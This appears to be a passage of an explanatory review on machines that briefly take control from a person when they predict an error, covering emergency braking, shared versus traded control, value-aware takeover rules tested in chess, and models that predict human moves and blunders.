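# AI that takes over from a person when it predicts an error: costs, switching rules and autonomy

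## What it means for an AI to take over from a person

Some machines leave a person in control of a task, take over briefly when they detect signs of a coming mistake, and then give control back. Cars and combat aircraft already carry such systems, and researchers have tried the same arrangement with chess players and people landing a simulated spacecraft. The subject spans robotics, human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible).

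Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example. Twenty manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Suppose a driver travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is looking down at a phone, and a car has stopped 30 metres ahead. Sensors measure the gap and the closing speed, and the system divides the gap by the speed to get the time to collision, which is two seconds. It sounds a warning. If the driver still hasn't braked a second later, 15 metres remain, and a car braking at 9 metres per second squared on a dry road needs 12.5 metres to stop. The system brakes at that point, because braking half a second later would only have reduced the speed of the crash.

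UN Regulation 152, reproduced in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), sets out the same order of detection, warning and braking. It also lets the driver cancel the braking at any moment by a deliberate act, such as steering away or flooring the accelerator.

The driver is the person in control, before the warning and again afterwards. The prediction is cruder than it may look. The system forecasts a collision from a distance and a speed, and it picks up something about the driver only when the warning brings no response. Nothing in the calculation represents where the driver is looking or what the driver would have done next. The braking is the takeover. The hand-back comes when the danger has passed and the driver again decides how fast the car goes. A driver who floors the accelerator to call off the braking performs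 a human override. (Many papers also use "override" for the machine's own act, which blurs the direction of control.)

Broadly, a takeover happens when an AI substitutes its own action for the person's, for one step or a short stretch, without the person having asked at that moment. Emergency braking is a takeover even if the driver chose the car for that feature, because the driver did not ask for the brakes when they came on. Cruise control is not a takeover, because the driver deliberately hands over control of the speed.

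### Advice, shared control and the reverse case

A single braking system can include both a takeover and arrangements that people confuse with one. In 2024, NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, issued a rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that covers a warning, automatic braking if the driver does not respond to it, and extra braking force if the driver brakes too weakly. The automatic braking is a takeover. The warning is only advice, since the driver can ignore it and it does not itself change what the car does. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study advice more generally, in a setting where the user keeps full control and accepts or rejects each suggestion, so the AI can change the outcome only with the user's consent.

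The extra braking force is a form of shared control, because foot and machine work the brakes together. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. When person and computer work on the same task at the same time, they share control; when they work on it at different times, they trade it. In a common version of shared control, which Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe for cars, a weight λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two inputs:

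input to the car = λ × (driver's input) + (1 − λ) × (machine's input)

When the driver's weight, λ, is 0.7, a driver who steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers straight ahead gets 7 degrees left. Under traded control, λ can only be 1 or 0. A takeover changes it from 1 to 0, and handing control back returns it to 1. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) therefore class emergency braking as traded control that can start without the driver. They also complain that even experts misuse the term "shared control". Wang and colleagues give the 1978 definitions of shared and traded control the wrong way round.

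Full automation differs more clearly from taking over, because the machine chooses every action and the person makes no decision for it to replace. The flight computers that keep aerodynamically unstable military aircraft in the air are a similar case. De Winter and colleagues do not count these as shared control because no pilot could do that job by hand. For the same reason, the computer is not taking over from the pilot.

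Most research on changes of control is about the opposite case, in which a person takes over from a machine. De Winter and colleagues mention a survey of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take control from an automated car. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working over 400 sessions with an AI agent that operates a web browser. They measured a hand-back rate, the share of human interventions after which the agent acted at least once more. Some users stepped in early and reliably gave control back, while others stepped in late and tended to finish the job themselves. Hand-back does not always follow a takeover, so anyone designing a takeover in either direction has to provide for it.

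A machine taking over from a person differs from a person taking over from a machine, though. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person supervising a robot, with only one of them in control at any time. The person can take control from the robot at will, but the robot can take control from the person only if the person agrees. Emergency braking takes control without the driver's agreement, which this model rules out, so results about people taking over from machines do not carry over just by swapping the roles.

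### States, actions and values

Most of the recent work describes the person's task as a Markov decision process, which is a set of situations, called states, with a list of possible actions in each. Every action brings an immediate reward, which can be negative, and leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if a driver's tiredness affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

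The stopped car example has two states, Far and Near, and the episode ends in a safe stop or a crash. The rewards and frequencies below are invented.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | How often this driver does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | brake gently | −1 | safe stop | 90% |
| Far | carry on | 0 | Near | 10% |
| Near | brake hard | −5 | safe stop | 80% |
| Near | carry on | −100 | crash | 20% |

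The last column is the driver's policy, which is the rule for choosing an action in each state and here involves chance. The value function V gives the expected total reward from a state onward under a given policy. From Near, this driver's expected total reward is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−100) = −24.

Q is the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy from then on:

Q(state, action) = expected value of [reward now + V(next state)]

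Braking at Far has a Q of −1. Carrying on at Far has a Q of 0 + (−24) = −24. Weighting these by how often the driver does each gives V(Far) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−24) = −3.3. These figures come from the human value function because they assume that the same fallible driver keeps driving.

Now suppose a flawless driver takes over from Near onward. That driver always brakes, so V(Near) is −5, and the Q of carrying on at Far rises from −24 to −5. The apparent size of the mistake changes only because we assume a different driver after Far, since the action and the road are the same.

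*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses these tools to define a takeover precisely. A gating function φ gives the probability, in each state, that the AI's action is carried out instead of the person's. If the AI always brakes at Near and never acts at Far, V(Near) rises from −24 to −5, and V(Far) rises from −3.3 to −1.4.

Dieckow and Murena's formula for advice has the same form but replaces φ with the probability that the user accepts a suggestion. If the driver heeds a "brake now" signal at Near half the time and otherwise behaves as before, V(Near) is −14.5 and V(Far) is −2.35, which is half the improvement from takeover. Mathematically, advice and takeover differ only in whether the person or the machine sets that number.

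The example also shows a weakness of taking over. At Near, this driver would have braked unaided four times out of five, so most of the AI's interventions there replace an action that would have been right anyway. If there is time, warning the driver first is one way to find out whether the AI needs to intervene.

### From fixed roles to predicted errors

In the 1950s engineers divided work between people and machines using lists of what each did better, the best known of which Paul Fitts edited in 1951. Each function was permanently assigned to whichever was better at it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces the break with this practice to a US Air Force project on cockpit automation at the University of Illinois in 1974. The investigators found that the pilot and the computer chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. William Rouse, who later described the project,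 recalled asking why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably. That question led to adaptive automation, in which control of a function moves between person and machine as conditions change.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report supplied a scale for describing such arrangements. In the ten-level version Inagaki gives, the computer offers no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10. At level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Inagaki places the ground-collision system of combat aircraft at level 6, since the computer first warns the pilot to pull up and flies the manoeuvre only if the pilot does not respond. Emergency braking with a prior warning also fits level 6. The scale ranks how much the machine decides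 but does not cover how long it stays in control or how it hands control back.

Rouse argued in 1988 that the machine should be able to start a takeover, because people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough capacity left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably have done the task alone. The laboratory evidence Inagaki collects is mixed. In a 1991 experiment, people managed a resource task more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to switch the automation on. A 1994 experiment found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial than leaving it to the computer when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. Those conditions are much closer to the case of the driver with the phone, and the result supports Rouse's argument more for emergencies than for ordinary work.

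Inagaki also sorts the triggers for handing control to a machine into three types, a classification that anticipates the present research. Critical events, such as an imminent collision, are easy to program as triggers but take little account of the particular person. Measurements of the person, such as heart rate or performance, reflect the individual, but a drop in performance appears only after the person needed help. A model of the person could in principle predict that need, though Inagaki noted in 2003 that good models were hard to build.

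In shared autonomy, a field of robotics, a person steers a robot arm or a drone and an AI "copilot" corrects the commands. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) write in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that earlier copilots were active at every step, and designers tuned by hand how much of the person's input to keep. Their copilot instead replaces the person's action only when its own has a higher expected return (Q) for every goal the person might have. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) had earlier described a copilot trained to choose when to intervene, with a cap on interventions per episode and a penalty for attempts beyond it.

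These copilots mostly lacked a detailed forecast of what the person would do, which large records of human behaviour now make possible in some domains. Narayanan and colleagues adapted an existing chess network to 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess, with the players' ratings as an input. For a player of a given strength, the network estimates how likely each move is and what result to expect if that player carries on. These outputs, the human policy and the human value function, are the kind of model Inagaki's third trigger called for. The AI can then take over a limited share of the moves, where the player's likely choice falls furthest short. The chess study extends 2022 work by Yu and Ho, who used theoretical models of human behaviour in a small grid world. Related research, including a 2025 paper by Straitouri and colleagues, narrows the person's options and lets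 the person choose among them.

Learned switching has not replaced simple rules. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the wider field of AI assistance, counts nine works that learn their intervention policy and six that use rules or thresholds, while the rest use a single intervention fixed in advance. Rules are easy to inspect but fail when conditions change. Learned policies adapt to the individual, but hardly any of the reviewed work specifies what such a policy is allowed to do, and to whom.

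Whether such a machine is worth having depends on when a takeover helps, what drawbacks it has, and whether it respects the person it is meant to help. Predicting the person's next move isn't enough to answer these questions. For the driver at Far, carrying on may be a grave mistake or a slight one depending on who drives next, so even deciding when a takeover helps requires a definition of error. A takeover that prevents a crash may still startle or annoy the driver, and a chess player may prefer losing unaided to having the machine replace a move.

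## What counts as an error worth correcting

The word "error" covers at least four different things, and a machine that corrects one of them may overlook another or even cause it.

An error most often means a departure from the best possible action. Chess programs can measure this for any move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses win probability loss, which is how far a strong program's estimate of the chance of winning drops after a move. The best move has a loss of zero. Because the estimate comes from a strong program, it reflects how a strong player would fare from the new position, regardless of who is actually playing.

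An action can also be an error because it lowers the result that this particular person can expect. The human value function measures that expected result, taking the person's later mistakes into account. In the braking example, carrying on at Far lowers the expected result by 23 points if the same driver handles the rest, compared with 4 if a flawless driver does.

Other errors matter because nobody can undo them. Once the gap to a stopped car is shorter than the braking distance, a crash follows no matter who brakes. Until then the driver can still recover from any mistake. Late braking still makes the crash less violent, so the point at which it is too late to act depends on whether the aim is to prevent the crash or to reduce the harm. In chess, win probability loss stops being informative in lost positions. A player with no chance of winning has no win probability left to lose, so even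 a terrible move registers as a small error. Hamade and colleagues observe that a weak player can lose a winning position but can do little to improve a losing one.

Finally, an action may be an error because it fails to serve the person's own goals. The other definitions all rely on a score, which the system's designer usually chose. If a driver leaves the fastest route to look at the sea, the navigation system would count this as an error even though the driver is doing what they want.

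### A choice on which the definitions disagree

In an example from Dieckow and Murena, a user chooses between left and right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right gives no immediate reward and leads to a second choice, where right gives +1 and left gives −1. An expert goes right twice and gets 1, while an inexperienced user goes left at the start and gets 0.5. If the inexperienced user reached the second choice, they would pick at random and get 0 on average.

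Suppose an AI takes over only for the first move, makes the move an expert would make, and hands control back. The user then faces a choice they don't understand, and their expected result falls from 0.5 to 0. If the AI also takes over at the later choice, the result is 1. The same opening move can therefore raise or lower the user's expected result by 0.5, depending on who makes the next move.

| Action | Departs from the best action? | Lowers this user's expected result? | Makes a loss unavoidable? |
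| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left at the start | yes, by 0.5 | no | no |
| Right at the start | no | yes, by 0.5 | no |
| Left at the later choice | yes, by 2 | yes, by 2 | yes |

The table has no column for the user's own goals because they can't be inferred from the rewards. A user who wants above all to avoid −1 is right to go left at the start, while one who wants to learn the harder route might go right and accept the risk.

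Moral philosophers have long disagreed about choices like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews the paper, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never does the review, the student gets no offer, which is what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, while actualists hold that she ought to decline, because she would not do the review.

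A possibilist would call the user's left turn an error because an expert would go right, while an actualist would leave it alone because this user would be lost after turning right.

One complaint about actualism is that it lets Procrastinate use her laziness as an excuse. Whatever its force in ethics, this complaint has little force against takeovers, because the machine is choosing on behalf of someone else. A friend who knew Procrastinate's habits could likewise advise her to decline while still believing that she ought to agree and do the work. The user in the example also isn't lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such predictions can also hold because the person is ignorant or lacks the dexterity to perform the later act, and a weak chess player is in much the same position. The practical issue for a takeover is who will act next. If the machine hands back control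 after one step, the person will act next, so the calculation should include their habits.

### Advice that the user follows only sometimes

The same trap exists for advice. Suppose the AI always suggests the expert's action, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Dieckow and Murena's formula for the expected result is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

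The user ignores the first suggestion with probability 1 − α, goes left and collects 0.5, which gives the first term. With probability α², the user accepts both suggestions and collects 1. A user who accepts only the first suggestion then picks at random and gets 0 on average.

Compared with no advice, accepting twice gains 0.5, and accepting once and then refusing loses 0.5. Advice therefore helps only if the user is more likely to accept than refuse at the later choice, which means α must be above one half. Below that, advice makes the expected result worse, with a minimum of 0.4375 when α is one quarter. Even this is far better than the result of 0 after a single takeover, because the takeover always puts the user in the difficult position and then gives no help there. No constant acceptance rate can produce that combination.

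*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants rejected 71% of the recommendations from a data-driven tool. The paper also shows that for any acceptance rate strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which the optimal advice leaves people worse off than no advice, by as wide a margin as one likes. In its example, the person's ordinary route avoids a state in which they would choose badly. That state might represent a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The optimal advice leads through it to gain a small bonus. In one numerical version, the doctor has to follow the advice more than 95% of the time before it beats ordinary practice.

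A proof of this kind shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. The problem also has a remedy. Dieckow and Murena distinguish the task-optimal policy, which is best for someone who will carry it out perfectly, from the user-optimal policy, which is best given how this user behaves and how often they accept advice. In the three-state example, user-optimal advice is to go left at the start whenever α is below one half. If the AI knows the user's habits and acceptance rate, user-optimal advice never leaves the user worse off than no advice. When Dieckow and Murena gave the AI wrong estimates, performance fell most where it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. A takeover system would make the equivalent mistake if it led someone into a hard position on the assumption that it would be in control there too.

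### The value-aware rule

Narayanan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for a machine that may take over once. Since the person makes every later decision, the expected total from the state where the AI acts is the Q of its action under the human policy. Without the takeover it would have been the human value function V. The benefit of the takeover is the difference between them:

value gap = human Q(state, AI's action) − human V(state)

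In a given state, V is the same whichever action the AI picks, so the best action is the one with the highest human Q. V averages the Q values of the person's own actions, so the best action's Q is at least V. The gap between them is zero only if the person already takes only the actions that are best for them. A positive gap means the person could do better now, even if they become no more skilled later.

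Under the rule, the AI finds the best action in each state, then takes over at the state where the gap is largest. The second step is less secure than the first, because waiting for the largest gap can lead to a worse total. For the driver, the gap is 2.3 at Far (−1 for braking against an expected −3.3) and 19 at Near (−5 against −24). Narayanan and colleagues describe the state with the largest gap as the optimal place to intervene if the AI knows the whole course of events beforehand. But if the AI knows that the driver will carry on to Near, waiting until then gives a total of −5, while braking at Far would have given −1. The gap at Near is so large partly because the driver's earlier mistake has already made the situation worse.

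When the AI doesn't know what is coming, according to the paper, it must compare the gain from acting now with the expected gain from saving its one takeover for later. This is an optimal stopping problem. At Far, acting now gains 2.3. Waiting gains 19 if the driver reaches Near, which happens one time in ten, so it is worth 1.9 on average. The AI should therefore act at Far, although nine drivers in ten would have braked there unaided. Subtracting half a point for each takeover would reverse the decision.

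The value gap looks different if an expert is going to play on:

value gap with an expert to follow = expert Q(state, AI's action) − average expert Q of the person's own actions

At Far this gap is only 0.4, because an expert would make up for most of the harm of carrying on. An AI that wrongly assumed that an expert would drive afterwards would have little reason to step in early. In the three-state example, the same assumption leads to the opposite mistake, because going right at the start has a gap of +0.5 if an expert acts afterwards and −0.5 if the user does.

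A method can still work well if it assumes that an expert plays on after the correction. Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, extracted short tips from records of play and gave them to people managing a virtual kitchen. Narayanan and colleagues class this as a method that compares human play with optimal play and ignores the mistakes people make afterwards, yet the tips significantly improved performance. One likely reason is that the tips also changed later play, as participants combined them with their own experience and found further ways to improve. A takeover replaces one action and, at least at first, leaves the person's habits unchanged, so it matters much more whether the method assumes that the person or an expert plays on.

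### When the machine can take over more than once

If the AI can take over again later, the human Q is no longer the right measure, because it assumes that the person makes every later decision. The correct value would come from the combined policy of the person and the AI, but it depends on when the AI will take over later, which is what the designer is trying to work out.

Narayanan and colleagues avoid the circularity with an approximation. They keep the human Q, assume takeovers are rare enough that the human still mostly determines the course of play, and use a limited number of takeovers where the gaps are largest.

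The approximation fails in the three-state example. An AI with two takeovers could secure a result of 1. But the human Q of going right at the start is 0, and leaving the user alone gives 0.5, so the AI never acts. The user therefore never reaches the later choice, where a takeover would be worth a full point. Going right at the start is worthwhile only if the AI accounts for its own help at the next step.

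That is an extreme case, because a machine that takes over twice in a two-step task does everything. In a chess game with forty moves a side, a player still chooses 95% of their own moves after two takeovers, so the approximation is more likely to hold.

### The chess simulations

To find out, Narayanan and colleagues needed estimates of the human policy and the human value function, and took both from their network trained on 256 million positions. The positions came from players rated between 400 and 2800, in equal numbers at each level. (On Lichess, according to Hamade and colleagues, a rating of 1100 is at roughly the 20th percentile and 1900 at the 83rd.)

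The first test allowed one takeover. It used 100,000 random positions from real games at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400). In each position, the researchers compared three moves: the one the human had played; the one chosen by Stockfish, a leading chess program that assumes strong play afterwards; and the one with the highest expected result for a player of that rating, which they call Valuemax. The network then played 64 games from each resulting position, imitating a human of that rating on both sides.

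Valuemax had a higher win rate than both alternatives at every rating, counting a draw as half a win. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400. The theory predicts this narrowing, because the closer a player comes to perfect play, the less it matters whether the calculation assumes a human or an expert will play the rest of the game.

These leads come from replacing one move at a random moment in a game, which helps explain why they look small. A more serious worry is that the same network chose the Valuemax move and then played the games that tested it. If its predictions of how humans continue are wrong, the error affects both the choice and the test.

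Hamade and colleagues found a larger effect in a different kind of game. Each team paired a strong program with Maia, which imitates human players and was set to a rating of 1100. Before every move, a coin toss decided which teammate would play it. One team's strong program was Leela, which is superhuman. The other team's strong program looked two moves ahead (one by each side), allowing for each way the coin might fall. This program scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team.

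Measured against the best possible move, the winning program played slightly worse than Leela. Its moves lost an average of 1.37 points of win probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak teammate lost an average of 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak teammate lost 4.21. The winning team therefore lost 0.21 points more per move by the strong program but 0.84 points less per move by the weak player.

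Only some of this came from helping the teammate. Hamade and colleagues separated help from what they call tricking, or leading the weak opponent into a mistake. The program increased the loss on the weak opponent's next move by 1.38 points. It reduced the loss on its teammate's next move by 0.61 points when the weak opponent moved in between, and by 1.88 points when Leela did.

Valuemax may benefit from the same mixture of effects. Narayanan and colleagues gave both sides the same human rating, so a move could score well because the player would know how to follow it up or because the opponent was likely to make a mistake. The chess figures may therefore overstate what the rule can achieve in tasks with no opponent, such as driving toward a stopped car.

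The second test allowed many takeovers per game. The AI took over whenever the expected improvement passed a threshold, which the researchers varied to change how often this happened. They played 2,560 games for each combination of rating, threshold and type of move. For players rated 800, Valuemax's moves did better than Stockfish's even when the AI made as many as half of the player's moves, but for players rated 2400 they did better only up to a share of about 5%. When the AI made a large enough share of the moves, Stockfish's did better at every rating.

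The reversal follows from the approximation. When the AI makes most of the moves, a strong player usually makes the moves after each takeover, so the assumption of expert play becomes more accurate. Weak players are so far below expert standard that assuming human play remains the better guide for longer as the AI's share of moves grows. A designer therefore can't decide what counts as an error before choosing a budget, because a larger budget changes which actions deserve correction.

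The positions where the AI took over also fit the idea that what counts as an error depends on the person. For players rated 800, when the AI took over on about 5% of moves, a poorly defended enemy king was 19 percentage points more common in those positions than in others. The pattern was much weaker among stronger players. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that beginners need help finishing an attack, while good players already know how to deliver checkmate. They present this only as a correlation.

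### The study with human players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players from local chess clubs, rated between 800 and 2400. Each played 30 fast games against the network set to a suitable rating. Every game began from a position in which a human, Stockfish or Valuemax had already chosen the next move, and each player had ten games of each kind.

Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the Valuemax move than after either of the other moves. In the lowest-rated group, the win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher after the Valuemax move than after Stockfish's. Among the seven players rated above 2000, the study found no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish.

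The size of these effects is a poor guide to ordinary games, because the researchers chose 100 positions in which the network predicted that Valuemax would lead both Stockfish's move and typical human play by at least 20 points. They did so because the average difference is small, and detecting it in random positions could have taken tens of thousands of games. The experiment shows that weaker players do gain an advantage in positions where the network predicts a large one, but it doesn't show how often players meet such positions.

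The results for the strongest players give reason to doubt the network's predictions. It forecast a lead of at least 20 points for them too, and a real lead of that size would probably have shown up in 70 games for each kind of move. Picking the positions with the largest forecasts tends to select those where the forecast is too high, and strong players are also harder to model. A lead of five points could easily have gone unnoticed, so the results don't show that the two kinds of move are equally good for strong players.

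Strictly speaking, nobody in this study experienced a takeover, because the move was already on the board when play began. No player saw the AI replace a choice of their own, and none could refuse. The study tests whether people can make better use of the positions Valuemax creates, but not how they would react if a machine moved for them mid-game.

### How much good timing is worth

The single-takeover tests put the AI's move at a moment someone else had chosen. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) focuses on the choice of moment. It studies cheating, in which a weak player gets a few moves from a strong program and hides them among their own. A cheat wants this help and a person subject to a takeover hasn't asked for it, but the effect on the score is the same because the weak player always plays the supplied move.

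Keren used Stockfish for both players and for the helper. White and Black played at a reduced strength of 1500, and a full-strength version could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without help, White scored about 0.51 per game, slightly more than half because White moves first. The scores with help are averages over a million games.

| Moves replaced, at most | Random timing | Fixed thresholds | Gain now compared with waiting |
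| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

A strong move raises the score by 15 to 20 points at a well-chosen moment but by almost nothing at a random one, and four well-timed moves bring White close to winning every game. With fixed thresholds, the strong program steps in when its move would improve the position by at least a set amount. The better method estimates how the move would change the final result if weak players finished the game, and steps in only if that gain is large enough compared with what waiting would offer, which is the stopping problem again. Because this method changes both how gain is measured and how waiting is treated, its lead over fixed thresholds can't be credited to either change alone.

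The 2-point difference between Valuemax and Stockfish's move looks small next to these figures. The two studies used different players, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a machine allowed only a few takeovers has more to gain from recognising when to take over than from fine-tuning the move.

The scores would be lower for people. Keren compared how well the weakened program and human players of about the same rating converted an advantage. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the program scored 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Over all the positions compared, humans scored about 0.08 less, so Keren estimates that a realistic score with one well-timed move is about 0.63 instead of 0.71, which is still a large gain over 0.51. The human value function has to come from human play because the same position is worth less to a person than to a program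 with the same nominal rating.

### Errors by whose goals

All these calculations treat the score as the player's goal. Chess players generally want to win, but they may also want to improve. Narayanan and colleagues point out that an AI that always steps in where an error would hurt the score most could deprive learners of the positions they most need to practise. A takeover that helps in the present game may therefore be a mistake for a player who wants to get better.

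In other tasks the conflict is built into the score. Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant on a simulated user crossing a grid to reach a target. Reaching the target earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The user is also drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others, but these preferences don't enter the score. If the user takes ten extra steps to avoid a landmark they dislike, they lose 0.1 points. A "user-optimal" assistant in this setting takes the user's habits into account to get them to the target, not to satisfy their preferences.

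Workers also depart from a machine's recommendations for their own reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm chooses a box for each order. Some workers packed orders into smaller boxes than it recommended, because it didn't account for goods that fold or compress. They were right by the company's own standard. Other workers may have picked larger boxes to save themselves effort, at a cost to the company. In that case the disagreement is about goals, and better information wouldn't resolve it.

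Neither description fits the merchants who rejected 71% of their tool's recommendations well. Profitability fell by nearly 6% overall, so on average their judgement was worse than the tool's. But for products in their growth phase, rejecting the tool's forecasts raised profits, perhaps because the tool had little sales history to use. If the machine had taken over whenever the merchants disagreed with it, it would have corrected many real errors but introduced new ones where their judgement was better.

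Before correcting a deviation, a machine would need to determine whether the person made a slip, has information the machine lacks, or wants something else. Records of behaviour often aren't enough to tell. A user who walks around a landmark leaves the same track whether they dislike the landmark or have misread the map.

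## Predicting an error before it happens

Once a designer has defined what counts as an error, the machine has to detect one early enough to prevent harm. It may assess an action the person has already taken, forecast one they are about to take, or detect signs that they are in no condition to act well. People call all three "prediction", but they differ in how certain the prediction is and how much time the machine has to respond.

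### Entered actions, coming actions and risky states

Predicting an error involves the least uncertainty when the person has already entered the action, because only its consequences and the person's intention are still unknown. A car's computer registers the accelerator as soon as the driver presses it, and a chess website could hold a move back before showing it to the opponent. The time left to intervene varies a great deal. Delaying a chess move for a few seconds does little harm, but a driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake is already speeding up.

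A machine that forecasts a person's action has more time to act, but its forecast may be wrong. In the braking example, an immediate takeover at Near has a one-in-five chance of replacing a real mistake. Suppose that when this driver does brake, half the time it happens within half a second. If half a second passes without braking, the chance that the driver won't brake at all rises from one in five to one in three. The wait makes a takeover more likely to replace a real mistake, but at 15 metres per second the car travels another 7.5 metres in that time.

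Signs of drowsiness or overload can appear minutes before an error. But a drowsy driver may go many kilometres without making a mistake, and an estimate of drowsiness doesn't identify which action to replace when a mistake comes. On its own, the estimate is a better reason to warn the driver than to take over.

### Learning to imitate people

To predict someone's next action, a machine needs a model of how similar people behave. Behavioural cloning builds this model by training a neural network on records of situations, each paired with the action someone took. The network outputs a probability for every available action. If it gives the recorded action a probability p, its loss is −log p, and training reduces the average loss. When 70% of players in a game position choose one move and 30% choose another, the average loss is lowest if the network outputs exactly those percentages. The network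 therefore learns how often people make mistakes without anyone labelling which moves are mistakes.

Chess is the best-documented case because Lichess publishes billions of games with the players' ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a model that imitates human play, which Hamade and colleagues later used as a weak teammate. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. On games outside the training data, the best version predicted the human's move up to 52.9% of the time. Leela and Stockfish, chess engines built to win, matched the human's move at most 46% and 41% of the time, respectively.

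Weakening a strong chess program was a poor substitute for training one to imitate people. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it play worse, but every limited version still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because looking ahead led it to better moves than people play.

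### How well the models predict moves and blunders

Later models have improved on this, though the ceiling is well below 100% because, as *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) points out, even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately different models predicted players' moves on the same 884,049 positions: 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 57.1% for the paper's own model, Maia-3.

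Weaker players are harder to predict. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, tested a small model on 100,000 positions from each of eleven rating bands. The model correctly predicted the player's move 49.5% of the time for players rated below 1100 and 57.4% of the time for those rated between 1900 and 1999. A takeover system's predictions would therefore be least accurate for the people who most need its help. Even in the lowest band, though, the player's move was among the model's top five predictions 86% of the time.

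Otter also uses the last 20 moves and the clock. Without them, its overall accuracy drops from 55.2% to 47.6%. That drop may overstate how much they help, because Maia-2 had already done better than 47.6% from the board alone. Still, it makes sense that they help, because a tired or hurried player's next move depends on more than the position, even though the position contains nearly everything that matters under the rules.

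These figures are a poor guide to how well the models predict errors, because the models do worst on bad moves. Good moves tend to be obvious, and there are many ways to go wrong. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. Part of the problem comes from using only the model's most likely move. Suppose a model gives the good move a probability of 70% and each of ten blunders 3%. Its most likely move is the good one, so it appears to predict no blunder, even though it gives a 30% chance of one. A takeover system should add up the probabilities of the bad moves.

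Such sums can be accurate on average. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a model that takes as input both players' clocks and how long recent moves took. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, humans blundered 11.6% of the time. Moves sampled from the model's probabilities were blunders 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a matching model without clock data. When the researchers kept the same positions but gave the first model clock times with plenty of time left, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. This shows that the model was responding to time pressure and not just to the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

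To decide when to take over, an AI also needs to predict how the risk of error differs between positions. A model that put the risk at 11.6% in every position would match the average human error rate exactly, but its predictions couldn't be used to choose where to step in.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the harder task of predicting when a chess player will blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be one. Their test set held 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the clocks and an engine's evaluation. Models built to predict moves did far worse at this task. Most later work has measured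 how often a model matches the human's move, so it is unclear how much the prediction of individual blunders has improved since 2020.

The same researchers found it easier to predict whether more than a tenth of players would blunder in a common position. Their best network got this right 76.9% of the time. It seems easier to recognise a position where many players blunder than to predict when a particular player will blunder in it.

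### Models of one person

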